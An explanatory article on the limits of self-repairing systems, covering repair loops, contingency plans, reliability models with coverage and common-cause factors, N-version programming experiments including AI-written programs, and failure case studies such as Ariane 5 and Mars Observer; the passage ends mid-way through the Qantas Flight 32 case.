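# Limits of self-repair: compound and unanticipated failures, and the risk of drastic fallback actions

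## How self-repairing systems work

A self-repairing system detects, diagnoses and corrects its own faults without human help. Spacecraft depend on self-repair because their controllers often cannot act in time. Cloud services depend on it because a company with many thousands of servers has broken ones every day. Some power grids can locate a damaged line, cut it off and route current around it. Engineers also call this self-healing or fault tolerance. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats those two terms as synonyms, while *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (Mousavi, Azizi Babani and Flammini, 2020) reserves "self-healing" for restoring a running program and "self-repair" for correcting its code.

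Whether a system counts as repairing itself depends partly on where one draws its boundary. A server cannot replace its own disk, but the server and the technician who replaces it together form a larger system that does repair itself.

### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect or damage, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the loss of the service the system should provide. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and that many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites a corrupted value before anything reads it.

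*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a payment service. A new release stores objects in a cache with no size limit, which is the fault. Memory fills up, and the program keeps stalling while it frees space. The checkout page resends requests that aren't answered in time, and the extra traffic adds to the delay until the service misses its response target, which is the failure. Restarting the program empties the memory and reduces the delay for a while, but the problem returns because the cache still has no limit. Only going back to the previous release removes the fault. Much automated repair is like the restart in that it clears the error but leaves the fault in place.

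The meaning of the three words depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A disk's failure is a fault in the server that contains it, and if the server fails too, its failure is a fault in the service that runs on it. Self-repair tries to stop this chain before it reaches the user.

### The repair loop

Most self-healing software follows a design that two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess, set out in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). One part of the system does the useful work, and another part, the manager, watches and changes it. The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), which all draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses this scheme, but calls the two parts the "managed system" and the "managing system".

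For example, an online shop might run on two servers, A and B, with a program called a load balancer splitting incoming requests evenly between them. Outside the busiest hours, either server could handle all the traffic alone. The manager is another program, the health checker. Its stored model of the shop has four parts: two servers should be running, each should answer a test request within one second, a server that misses three answers in a row is dead, and the image for building a new server is in a certain file.

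- Monitor: every ten seconds the checker sends a test request to A and to B and records the answers.
- Analyse: the checker compares the record with the model. After A has missed three tests in a row, it marks A as dead.
- Plan: it looks up the response to a dead server, which is to take the server off the load balancer's list, build a new one from the image and put that on the list.
- Act: it carries out those steps, which take perhaps four minutes.

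Then the loop starts again, and the next test requests show whether the new server works. Customers may have noticed a few slow pages, but the shop had no spare server for about four and a half minutes.

Some versions of the loop have more steps. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists eight: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. Approval is a rule that determines whether a person must confirm the action before it runs. Verification needs its own step because a repair command can finish without an error and still leave the service down.

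The checker relies entirely on its stored model. If an engineer adds a server C but forgets to add it to the model, the checker will never test C. In *Adaptive Immunity for Software*, Naqvi, Astekin and colleagues (2021) consider this dependence a significant drawback of the whole approach, because such models are hard to write for a large system and hard to keep current as it changes.

### Retry, failover, fallback and safe mode

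Building a new server takes minutes, but a customer's request needs an immediate answer. Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sorts ways of handling critical failures into four categories. A retry performs the failed activity again, immediately or after a delay. For example, the load balancer sends the request to server A a second time. A proactive retry performs the activity several times in parallel and uses the first answer. Failover performs it on a different copy of the same component, so the request goes to server B. Fallback uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result. For example, if neither server can look up today's prices, the shop might show a list saved the night before.

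Failover and fallback are easy to confuse, but the difference matters in practice. A failover system such as B serves customers all day, so its operators have constant evidence that it works. Fallback code, such as the code that displays last night's prices, may not run for a year. Gabrielson compares fallback to airport staff writing flights on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Passengers need the whiteboards, but the boards are hard to read and keep up to date, and people copy things down wrongly. A fallback is nearly always worse than the normal mechanism in some respect, or it would be the normal mechanism. It is also hard to test, because an artificial fault in a quiet test environment seldom reproduces the conditions of a real one. Where Amazon's engineers cannot avoid a fallback, they try to run it alongside the normal path all the time, which Gabrielson would call failover.

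Safe mode is a reduced operating state that deliberately gives up most of the service to keep the system intact until people can diagnose the fault. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guideline from the laboratory that built the Voyager and Cassini probes, describes how a spacecraft cancels non-critical activities, switches off equipment it can do without and moves into a position where it can still receive commands. It should be able to stay in this state for about two weeks, and people on the ground diagnose the fault. The shop's equivalent would be a catalogue that customers can read while ordering is off.

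### The contingency plan and its four assumptions

In the planning step the health checker does not work anything out. It looks up an answer that somebody wrote earlier. The set of faults that designers foresaw, each with a prepared response, is the system's contingency plan, and one can write it as a table. For the shop it might look like this:

| Symptom | Presumed fault | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
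| A server misses three tests in a row | Dead server | Take it off the list and build a new one |
| Both servers answer slowly | Too much traffic | Start an additional server |
| A disk is over 90 per cent full | Old log files | Delete logs older than a week |
| Any other alarm | Unknown | Turn ordering off and alert an engineer |

Only the first three rows cover particular faults. In the last row, the system hands the problem over to people, as Kephart and Chess also proposed for a diagnosis that matches no known software patch. Naqvi and colleagues note that people can read rules of this kind and that computers process them quickly, even in large systems. But the rules can express only so much, and the response they trigger is often not the best one available. Calculating the best response for each situation gives better decisions but scales poorly.

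The table helps only if the designers foresaw the fault and included a row for it, the system detects the fault and identifies it correctly, and there is no other fault to handle at the same time.

Detection depends on what the monitor measures. A test that checks only whether a server responds will pass a server that returns the wrong prices. NASA asks for detection to be as direct as possible and prefers direct measurements to calculated ones. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that reasoning cannot recover information the system never recorded.

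Identifying a fault correctly is harder than the table suggests. Silence from server A is equally consistent with a dead machine and a cut cable between A and the checker. If the cable is cut, the prepared response takes a healthy server out of use. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and a repair program also acts on a hypothesis. In a large service, symptoms may also appear far from the cause. Zhao and colleagues describe how queues and repeated requests can make a program that depends on the broken one look more abnormal than the broken one itself. NASA therefore wants independent detections to agree before a spacecraft takes a severe action, such as an irreversible hardware swap, if one bad sensor could otherwise trigger it.

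To keep development simple, the same guideline does not require on-board protection against sabotage or operator errors, and usually not against design errors in the spacecraft's own hardware and software. Reviews and tests before launch fill only part of this gap, because they too cover only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

The requirement that faults come singly is the easiest to overlook because it isn't in the table. NASA advises designers to assume, at a minimum, that one fault occurs at a time and that the next arrives no earlier than the end of the response to the first. Recovery from several faults at once is a goal only where the faults and the responses to them are independent. The guideline also assumes that the hardware design keeps a failure from spreading to the spare unit or blocking the switch to it, but the laboratory reports "numerous instances" of supposedly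 redundant systems that did not transfer to the backup when the primary path stopped working.

Engineers measure how well self-repair works by its coverage, the probability that the system recovers after a fault. Avižienis and colleagues write that coverage can fall short because the repair mechanism has faults of its own or because the faults that occur in operation differ from those its designers assumed. Better programming helps with a buggy health checker, but even a flawless checker will carry out the wrong action from the table if the table rests on a wrong assumption.

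### Compound and unanticipated failures

In a compound failure, two or more faults act together. Avižienis and colleagues remark that later examination often shows that several coexisting faults caused a system failure. The shop can lose both its servers in three ways.

The simplest cause of a compound failure is coincidence. A's disk breaks, and while the checker spends four minutes building a replacement, B's power supply independently burns out. The faults can begin at different times as long as their effects overlap, so a fault that goes unnoticed for months leaves plenty of time for another to occur.

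In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. Suppose both servers run the same release, and the release crashes on 29 February. The checker finds two dead servers, applies the first row of the table twice, and builds two new servers from the same image, which also crash. Hardware can fail this way too. According to NASA, electromagnetic interference can affect both halves of a redundant pair.

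In a cascading failure, one fault causes the next. For example, if server A fails during the busiest hour, the load balancer sends all the traffic to server B, which then fails under double its usual load. Failover worked as its designers intended, but it spread the failure from A to B.

The cases differ in what would have prevented B's failure. Keeping A running would have prevented the cascade, but not a failure caused by B's power supply or the leap-year bug. Fixing the bug would have kept both servers running, whereas the disk and the power supply needed separate remedies. Spare servers help against coincidental failures, and against a cascade if there are enough of them, but they do not help against the bug if they run the same release.

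An unanticipated failure is one that has no matching entry in the contingency plan. It may be a single fault that nobody imagined, or a compound failure made up of familiar faults that nobody planned for together. The number of combinations grows quickly. A plan with entries for 20 single faults would need 190 more to cover every pair and another 1,140 to cover every group of three. The system can't always handle a pair by following the two single entries in turn. If A fails while the storage that holds the server image is also down, the system can't carry out the response to the server failure because it needs that storage.

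### Repair by AI agents

Some newer systems do not need a matching row in the table. An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model with a goal and tools for inspecting the system and sometimes changing it. According to Zhao and colleagues, a fixed pipeline goes through the same steps for every incident, while an agent chooses each observation or action based on what it has found so far. According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), language models can write a new repair script from the details of the incident and, at the highest level of automation, also run it. In the shop, an agent investigating the slow checkout might look through the logs, find that a new release went out an hour earlier, and write the commands to restore the old one, even though no row of the table mentions releases.

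This relaxes the requirement that designers foresee the fault, but the other requirements remain. The agent can still miss a fault or mistake one for another. It also introduces a new risk, because nobody has reviewed or tested the response before it runs. Eshun and colleagues therefore send known failures to fixed rules and use agents only for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context.

It is harder to say how much freedom agents have in practice. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate without changing anything, and two could make changes. One of those two executes only the actions its tooling supports and passes everything else to an engineer, and the other relies on being able to undo what it has done. The audit covers published research. Commercial products seem to go further, at least as their vendors describe them. Eshun and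 colleagues list one from ServiceNow, a business software company, whose agents both investigate faults and repair them.

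## How compound failures defeat spare parts and repair

If each of the shop's two servers has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing on any given day, the chance that both fail on the same day is 0.000001 per cent, or one in a hundred million, provided the failures are independent. Joe Magerramov gives this calculation and its condition in AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*. The shop is this well protected only if the switch to the surviving server also always works.

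Engineers include the probability that the switch succeeds in their calculations as coverage, c, which Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced in 1969 for self-repairing computers. If c is 0.99, one fault in a hundred takes the shop down even though it still has a working server.

### How long a repairable pair lasts

Sanders (2006), in *Computer System Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, shows the effect of coverage with a small Markov model. A Markov model lists the states of a system and the rates at which it moves between them, and it assumes that these rates depend only on the present state. Here the system has two identical units, either of which can carry the whole load. Each unit fails at a rate of λ per hour, so it lasts 1/λ hours on average. Technicians repair a failed unit at a rate of μ per hour, so a repair takes 1/μ hours on average. There are three states:

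- Both units work. Faults arrive at a combined rate of 2λ. The system recovers from a share c of them and carries on with one unit, which happens at the rate 2cλ. The other faults stop the whole system at once, at the rate 2(1 − c)λ.
- One unit works. Either the technicians finish the repair (rate μ) and both units work again, or the remaining unit fails (rate λ) and the system stops.
- The system has stopped. The calculation ends here, because it measures the mean time to failure, the average time until the system first stops.

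Let T₂ be the mean time to failure starting with two working units, and T₁ the same starting with one. With two working units, the first fault arrives after 1/(2λ) hours on average, and with probability c the system then has another T₁ hours to go:

T₂ = 1/(2λ) + c·T₁

With one working unit, the next event (a finished repair or a second breakdown) comes after 1/(λ + μ) hours on average. It is a finished repair with probability μ/(λ + μ), and then the system is back where it began:

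T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)]·T₂

Putting the second equation into the first gives

T₂ = [μ + (1 + 2c)λ] / [2λ(λ + (1 − c)μ)]

Suppose a unit fails once in 10,000 hours (λ = 0.0001) and a repair takes ten hours (μ = 0.1). A single unit with no spare lasts 10,000 hours on average, a little over a year. With perfect coverage, the pair lasts about 5.0 million hours, or more than 500 years. With c = 0.99, meaning that one recovery in a hundred is missed, the pair lasts about 456,000 hours, or 52 years, which is about one-eleventh as long.

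A fault hits one unit or the other every 5,000 hours. If coverage is perfect, the pair fails only when the second unit breaks during the ten-hour repair. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, so the pair survives about a thousand repairs on average. At 99 per cent coverage, one fault in a hundred stops the system by itself, which makes uncovered faults ten times as common as a second breakdown during repair.

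A small gap in coverage matters more when the units are more reliable and repair is faster. Sanders observes that lowering coverage by only 0.001 can reduce the benefit of the second unit by a factor of ten. Below c = 0.5, the pair does not last as long as one unit alone, because it suffers twice as many faults and survives fewer than half of them.

### When a second fault arrives during recovery

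In the example, a second fault is fatal if it occurs during the ten-hour repair. NASA's guideline lets designers assume that no second fault will occur until the response to the first is over, which is wrong for about one in a thousand ten-hour repairs. But the system is vulnerable from the moment the first fault occurs, which may be long before anyone notices it. If faults go unnoticed for an average of 1,000 hours before the ten-hour repair begins, the mean time to failure drops from 5.0 million hours to about 65,000, even with perfect coverage. Standby units are especially prone to unnoticed faults because they sit idle until they are needed.

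The model also assumes that the surviving unit fails no more often while the other is being repaired than it did before. In practice, it may carry twice its usual load. If that makes it ten times as likely to fail in any given hour, the pair lasts about 506,000 hours instead of 5.0 million. An overload can even sustain itself after the first unit returns to service.

Recovery also depends on parts of its own, such as the storage that holds the shop's server image, and a fault in one of them can interrupt the rebuild while server B is still healthy. Dugan and Trivedi (1989) therefore calculated coverage from the steps of the recovery itself and included events that interfere with it, in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*. They found that first trying to recover a unit, in case its error is temporary, can make the system less reliable than removing the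 unit immediately. If the damage is permanent, the attempt only keeps a broken unit in service and prolongs the window of vulnerability.

### Common causes, and why more spares stop helping

So far the two units have failed independently. The simplest way to include a common cause, such as the leap-year bug that crashes both of the shop's servers, is the beta-factor model. It splits each unit's failure rate in two. A share β comes from causes that disable both units together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one unit alone. When both units are working, common causes stop the system at the rate βλ, and independent faults reduce it to one unit at the rate 2(1 − β)λ. The remaining unit still fails at the rate λ. For perfect coverage, the same method as before gives

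T₂ = [μ + (3 − 2β)λ] / [λ(βμ + (2 − β)λ)]

With β = 5%, the pair lasts about 193,000 hours, less than half its life at 99 per cent coverage, even though the repair mechanism here never makes a mistake. The 5 per cent is only an illustration. The true share depends on what the units have in common and is hard to measure because a well-built pair seldom fails.

A designer who wants the pair to last longer might speed up repair or add a third unit. The table gives the mean time to failure, in hours, for both remedies. It assumes that one working unit out of three is enough, that technicians repair one unit at a time, and that a common-cause failure disables all the units.

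| Coverage and common causes | Two units, ten-hour repair | Two units, one-hour repair | Three units, ten-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, β = 0 | 5.0 million | 50 million | 1.7 billion |
| c = 0.99, β = 0 | 456,000 | 495,000 | 334,000 |
| c = 1, β = 5% | 193,000 | 199,000 | just under 200,000 |
| c = 0.99, β = 5% | 141,000 | 145,000 | 127,000 |

Both remedies work very well in the top row, but the figure of 1.7 billion hours is not credible. If even one failure in 10,000 had a common cause, the average could not exceed 100 million hours, no matter how many units there were.

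Faster repair does little in the other rows because it only shortens the window for a second breakdown, and most system failures in those rows have another cause. At 99 per cent coverage, the pair's mean time to failure cannot exceed 1/[2λ(1 − c)], or 500,000 hours, however fast the repair. With β = 5%, the limit is 1/(βλ), or 200,000 hours, and adding units does not raise it either.

At 99 per cent coverage, adding a third unit does more harm than good. Three units have 50 per cent more faults than two, and each fault has a one per cent chance of stopping the whole system. This added risk outweighs the benefit of surviving a second breakdown. At these failure and repair rates, a third unit is worth having only if coverage is above about 99.8 per cent. The calculation applies to spares whose faults can disturb the rest of the system, as they can when all the units are running and connected.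 A spare that stays switched off adds fewer such faults, but more chances for a fault to go unnoticed.

So beyond a certain point, a designer gains more by looking for what the units share than by adding another. Magerramov's list of what servers in a data centre can share includes power, cooling, the network, the naming system computers use to find one another, a bad batch of parts, and any command an operator runs on all servers at once. The load balancer also adds to the risk because it gives every server the same amount of work, so if one server reaches a software limit, the others are about to reach it too. AWS responds by separating its data centres into zones that share as little as possible, and its patching system never works in two zones at once.

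Separation does not help against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, a handbook for builders of uncrewed satellites, suggests addressing such mistakes with thorough reviews or, where these leave doubts, a second device of a different kind. For example, a magnetometer can give a rough idea of the spacecraft's orientation when the usual sensors cannot. The handbook does not cover tolerance of multiple faults.

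### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a design error in a duplicated unit.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, to measure its orientation and movement. One was active while the other ran alongside it as a "hot" standby, and the main computer was to switch to the standby as soon as the active unit failed. This was a sound arrangement for handling a broken gyroscope or a dead processor.

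Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this feature let crews restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different sequence and did not need it. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and one of the numbers in the alignment program grew with that speed. When the program tried to convert this number to a signed 16-bit integer, the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767 and the processor raised an error.

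The developers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed, and nobody had checked it against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

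The contingency plan for such an error was for the unit to report the failure, save a record of it in memory and shut its processor down. The standby unit did so 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and the resulting forces tore it apart.

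The board thought the shutdown, more than the conversion error, doomed the flight. It attributed the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a processor breaks at random, it makes sense to stop it and let the backup take over. But this error came from the software, and the response switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Restarting them was not feasible because orientation is hard to recalculate in flight. The board recommended that such units never stop sending their best estimate.

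In the model's terms, the designers had achieved high coverage of independent faults, but then a fault occurred for which β was 1. A third identical unit would have shut down in the same fraction of a second. The evidence for this account is unusually good because investigators recovered both units from the swamp around the launch site, read the data saved in their memory and reproduced the sequence in a simulation. The same simulation before launch would have exposed the error, but the project had replaced the real units with software models in its full-system tests.

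### Do different programs fail independently?

One possible remedy for identical programs failing together is to run different ones. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If each of three versions fails on a small fraction p of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3p² of inputs.

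In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, each of which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

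Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. With failure rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that no program fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, the probability that exactly one fails is P₁, and the probability of a shared failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that this gives about 127 shared failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

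About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and that people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

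They concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, so calculations that assume independence may overstate reliability. Voting still helped in their experiment. An average single program failed on 700 inputs per million, while an average group of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a group of three with the same individual failure rates would have failed on about one input per million.

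Algirdas Avižienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, objected strongly, as did his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the programs were too small to leave room for diversity, that the testing was inadequate and that a casual classroom exercise did not count as N-version programming. The critics' own experiment used six programs in six languages and a stricter process, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

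Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The published results of the six-language experiment included no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also argued that the experiment's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little chance to differ.

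The stronger evidence supports Knight and Leveson. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled the one their critics recommended, and the failures were again not independent. Groups of three again failed less often than single programs, at a rate of 0.0002 compared with 0.006. The remaining criticism, which Knight and Leveson conceded, is that all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

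Experiments of this kind cannot establish whether failures are independent in the most critical systems. In practice, American aviation rules allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, and at that rate a single computer would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

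### Programs written by AI

Few projects could afford to write every program three times, but language models have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification, but replaced the students with AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. As in the original experiment, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

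Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and several agent systems.

In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but most of that drop came from one bad program that any two good partners could outvote. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures across the 48 programs. Without it, the remaining programs average about 173 failures per million, not far above 131. Voting could do little about the mistake in the geometry, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.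 Ron and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling their result the strongest evidence so far in favour of N-version programming with agents.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader study of programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs delivered 43% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, and voting among five delivered 44%. However, most of the models were small or older, and stronger models had more distinctive failures. Shared failures were more marked on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, partly because there were more edge-case tests and the statistic grows with the number of tests.

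The choice of model mattered most, while changing the programming language made only a small difference and changing the prompt made almost none. Groups of three from a single model achieved only 0.27 of the possible improvement, and groups of five achieved 0.24. A repair agent that gets a substitute program from its own model is therefore much like the shop's health checker when it rebuilds both servers from the image with the leap-year bug.

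## Why contingency plans miss physical and unanticipated failures

An engineer could write the online shop's contingency plan in an afternoon, because it has only three rows for particular faults. A spacecraft or a power grid has thousands of parts, so its engineers need a systematic way to find out what can go wrong. The usual methods examine one part at a time.

### How engineers draw up a plan

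For machines, the standard method is failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. A failure mode is a way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. Engineers list the parts and the failure modes of each, then work out how each failure would affect the part itself, the subsystem around it and the whole mission.

*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team listed possible failures for Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and cannot contact Earth during many of its passes. Each line of their spreadsheet gives a part, its function, one failure mode, the possible causes and the worst effects, with a severity rating from 1 (possible loss of the spacecraft) to 4 (minor). An extra column records whether the failure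 could expose unprotected equipment to direct sunlight. Other columns record whether the spacecraft or people on the ground could detect the failure, how soon, and what they could do about it. The team then started from each harmful effect and looked for causes missing from the list.

Even so, Jones and colleagues call the method "blind to failures that happen in combination", because analysts typically consider one item at a time. Their severity scale marks redundant units whose joint loss would destroy the spacecraft, but it does not describe how they might all fail.

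Grid operators follow a similar rule, called N-1, which requires a grid with N elements to keep running within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Control-room software removes each element in turn from a model of the grid and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. After a real loss, operators rearrange the grid so that it can withstand another. The rule therefore depends, like NASA's guideline for spacecraft, on having time between faults.

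Albustami and Taha (2025) point out in *The Iberian Blackout* that the check calculates where the grid settles after a loss but ignores the overvoltage settings of protective relays at power plants. These relays disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. A grid can therefore pass the check even if losing one plant would briefly raise the voltage enough to disconnect the plant next to it.

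### Counting the combinations

There are too many combinations of faults for the engineers to analyse them all as well. A system with 200 parts has 200 single faults, 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples. If each entry takes an hour, one engineer needs five weeks for the single faults, about ten years for the pairs and more than 650 years for the triples. These figures assume that each part can fail in only one way. With three failure modes per part, there are 179,100 pairs and about 35 million triples.

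Most of these combinations will never occur, but the chance that at least one will can still be high. Suppose that each of the 200 parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing at some point during a mission, independently of the others. Any particular pair then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, but the chance that at least two parts fail is about 60 per cent. The engineers should expect a pair to fail, but they cannot tell which one. Nobody can replace a failed part on a distant spacecraft, so the second fault occurs in a system that the first has already weakened.

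A computer can simulate combinations of failures much faster than people can write them down, but people still have to choose the events, model how the parts affect each other, and prepare a response to the problems the simulation finds. Albustami and Taha, who built a fast screening program for power grids, acknowledge that it covers only the events in its library.

Grouping faults by their effect works better. Parker Solar Probe has nine critical conditions, including overheating, a low battery and too long a silence from Earth, each of which triggers one of three safe modes. Jones and colleagues intend these responses for faults that nobody has identified in advance or diagnosed in flight. The spacecraft can respond to overheating without identifying which of a million combinations of three faults caused it, as long as it has a working thermometer and a response that is right whatever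 the cause.

### Damage, bad measurements and harmful interactions

A contingency plan can fail even for faults it lists, because a command can restart a program or switch off a circuit but cannot mend a cracked component. Leitner's NASA Goddard Space Flight Center presentation, *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*, describes a short circuit in a capacitor on the Solar Dynamics Observatory in 2014. Controllers switched the power off and on many times, which had cleared other capacitor shorts, but this one remained, and they had to shut down part of an instrument. Engineers had found a leaky capacitor on the same circuit board during a test in 2007 and replaced it, but they left the rest of the batch in place.

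The same manufacturing flaw caused serious trouble on six spacecraft, according to Leitner. On one of them, the Earth-observing satellite Landsat-8, a stray current grew in the electronics of an infrared instrument. Controllers switched to the spare electronics, but a similar current appeared there about five months after the instrument had resumed normal work. The failover worked, but the spare had the same weakness, so this was a common-cause failure in which the two sets of electronics developed the problem months apart.

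A wrong measurement causes harm earlier, because the system responds to a situation that does not exist, as Ariane 5's main computer did. The system's model of itself can also lack the variable needed to diagnose a failure. Monperrus (2018), in *Software that Learns from its Own Failures*, gives the example of a program in which login fails only with a certain encryption method. The developer had the program record the user's name after each failed login, but not the encryption method, so the cause never appears in the record.

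Parts can also damage each other while each meets its own specification. In 2015, the radar on SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture, stopped working shortly after the satellite entered the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region of strong radiation. The project had relied on radiation-hardened parts, but the surrounding circuit and the radiation together pushed the voltage inside one of them above its rated limit, and it ruptured. Leitner blames a weak design that nobody had examined for this combination. Engineers tried for a month and a half to restart the radar without success, although the satellite's other main instrument kept working. A part-by-part analysis would have found nothing wrong with the hardened part unless it considered how the surrounding circuit would affect that part under strong radiation.

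### Mars Observer

NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) records that an independent board chaired by Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory considered 60 failure scenarios.

*The Loss of Mars Observer*, by Malin Space Science Systems, summarises the scenario the board thought most probable. In this scenario, the system that pressurised the fuel ruptured, and helium and liquid fuel leaked out under the spacecraft's thermal blanket. They escaped unevenly from the blanket's edges, which set the spacecraft spinning. The high spin rate triggered the prepared response, contingency mode, which interrupted the stored sequence of commands. The transmitter was off at the time, and the command to switch it back on was in that sequence.

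Interrupting planned activities makes sense if a spacecraft has only lost its orientation, because the next manoeuvre could make matters worse. In this scenario, the interruption also cut off the only people who could have diagnosed the leak.

The response would have been wrong in another way. A spacecraft can hold its orientation by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels inside it, but these wheels have a maximum speed, so thrusters must occasionally push against the spacecraft to let the wheels slow down again. Engineers call this momentum unloading. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) reports simulations of a propellant breach in which the spacecraft spun fast enough to drive several gyroscopes beyond their measuring range. The fault protection software would then have blocked all momentum unloading and kept the spacecraft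 from steadying itself. NASA concluded that a fault response must be correct in every state the spacecraft can be in and should not interrupt critical activities.

Nobody has proven that the breach happened. The spacecraft sent no data during or after the event, and the Coffey board left three other causes open, including a failure of the electrical power system. A separate board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reached the same general conclusions, although, according to JPL's *Potential causes of the loss of Mars Observer identified*, it weighted the hypotheses slightly differently. The simulations do establish that the prepared response was wrong for a breach of this kind. A better response might not have saved the spacecraft, since no command could have closed the rupture.

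### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, one of the four engines on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes significant damage to the aircraft's structure and systems. The crew carried out the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely back in Singapore.

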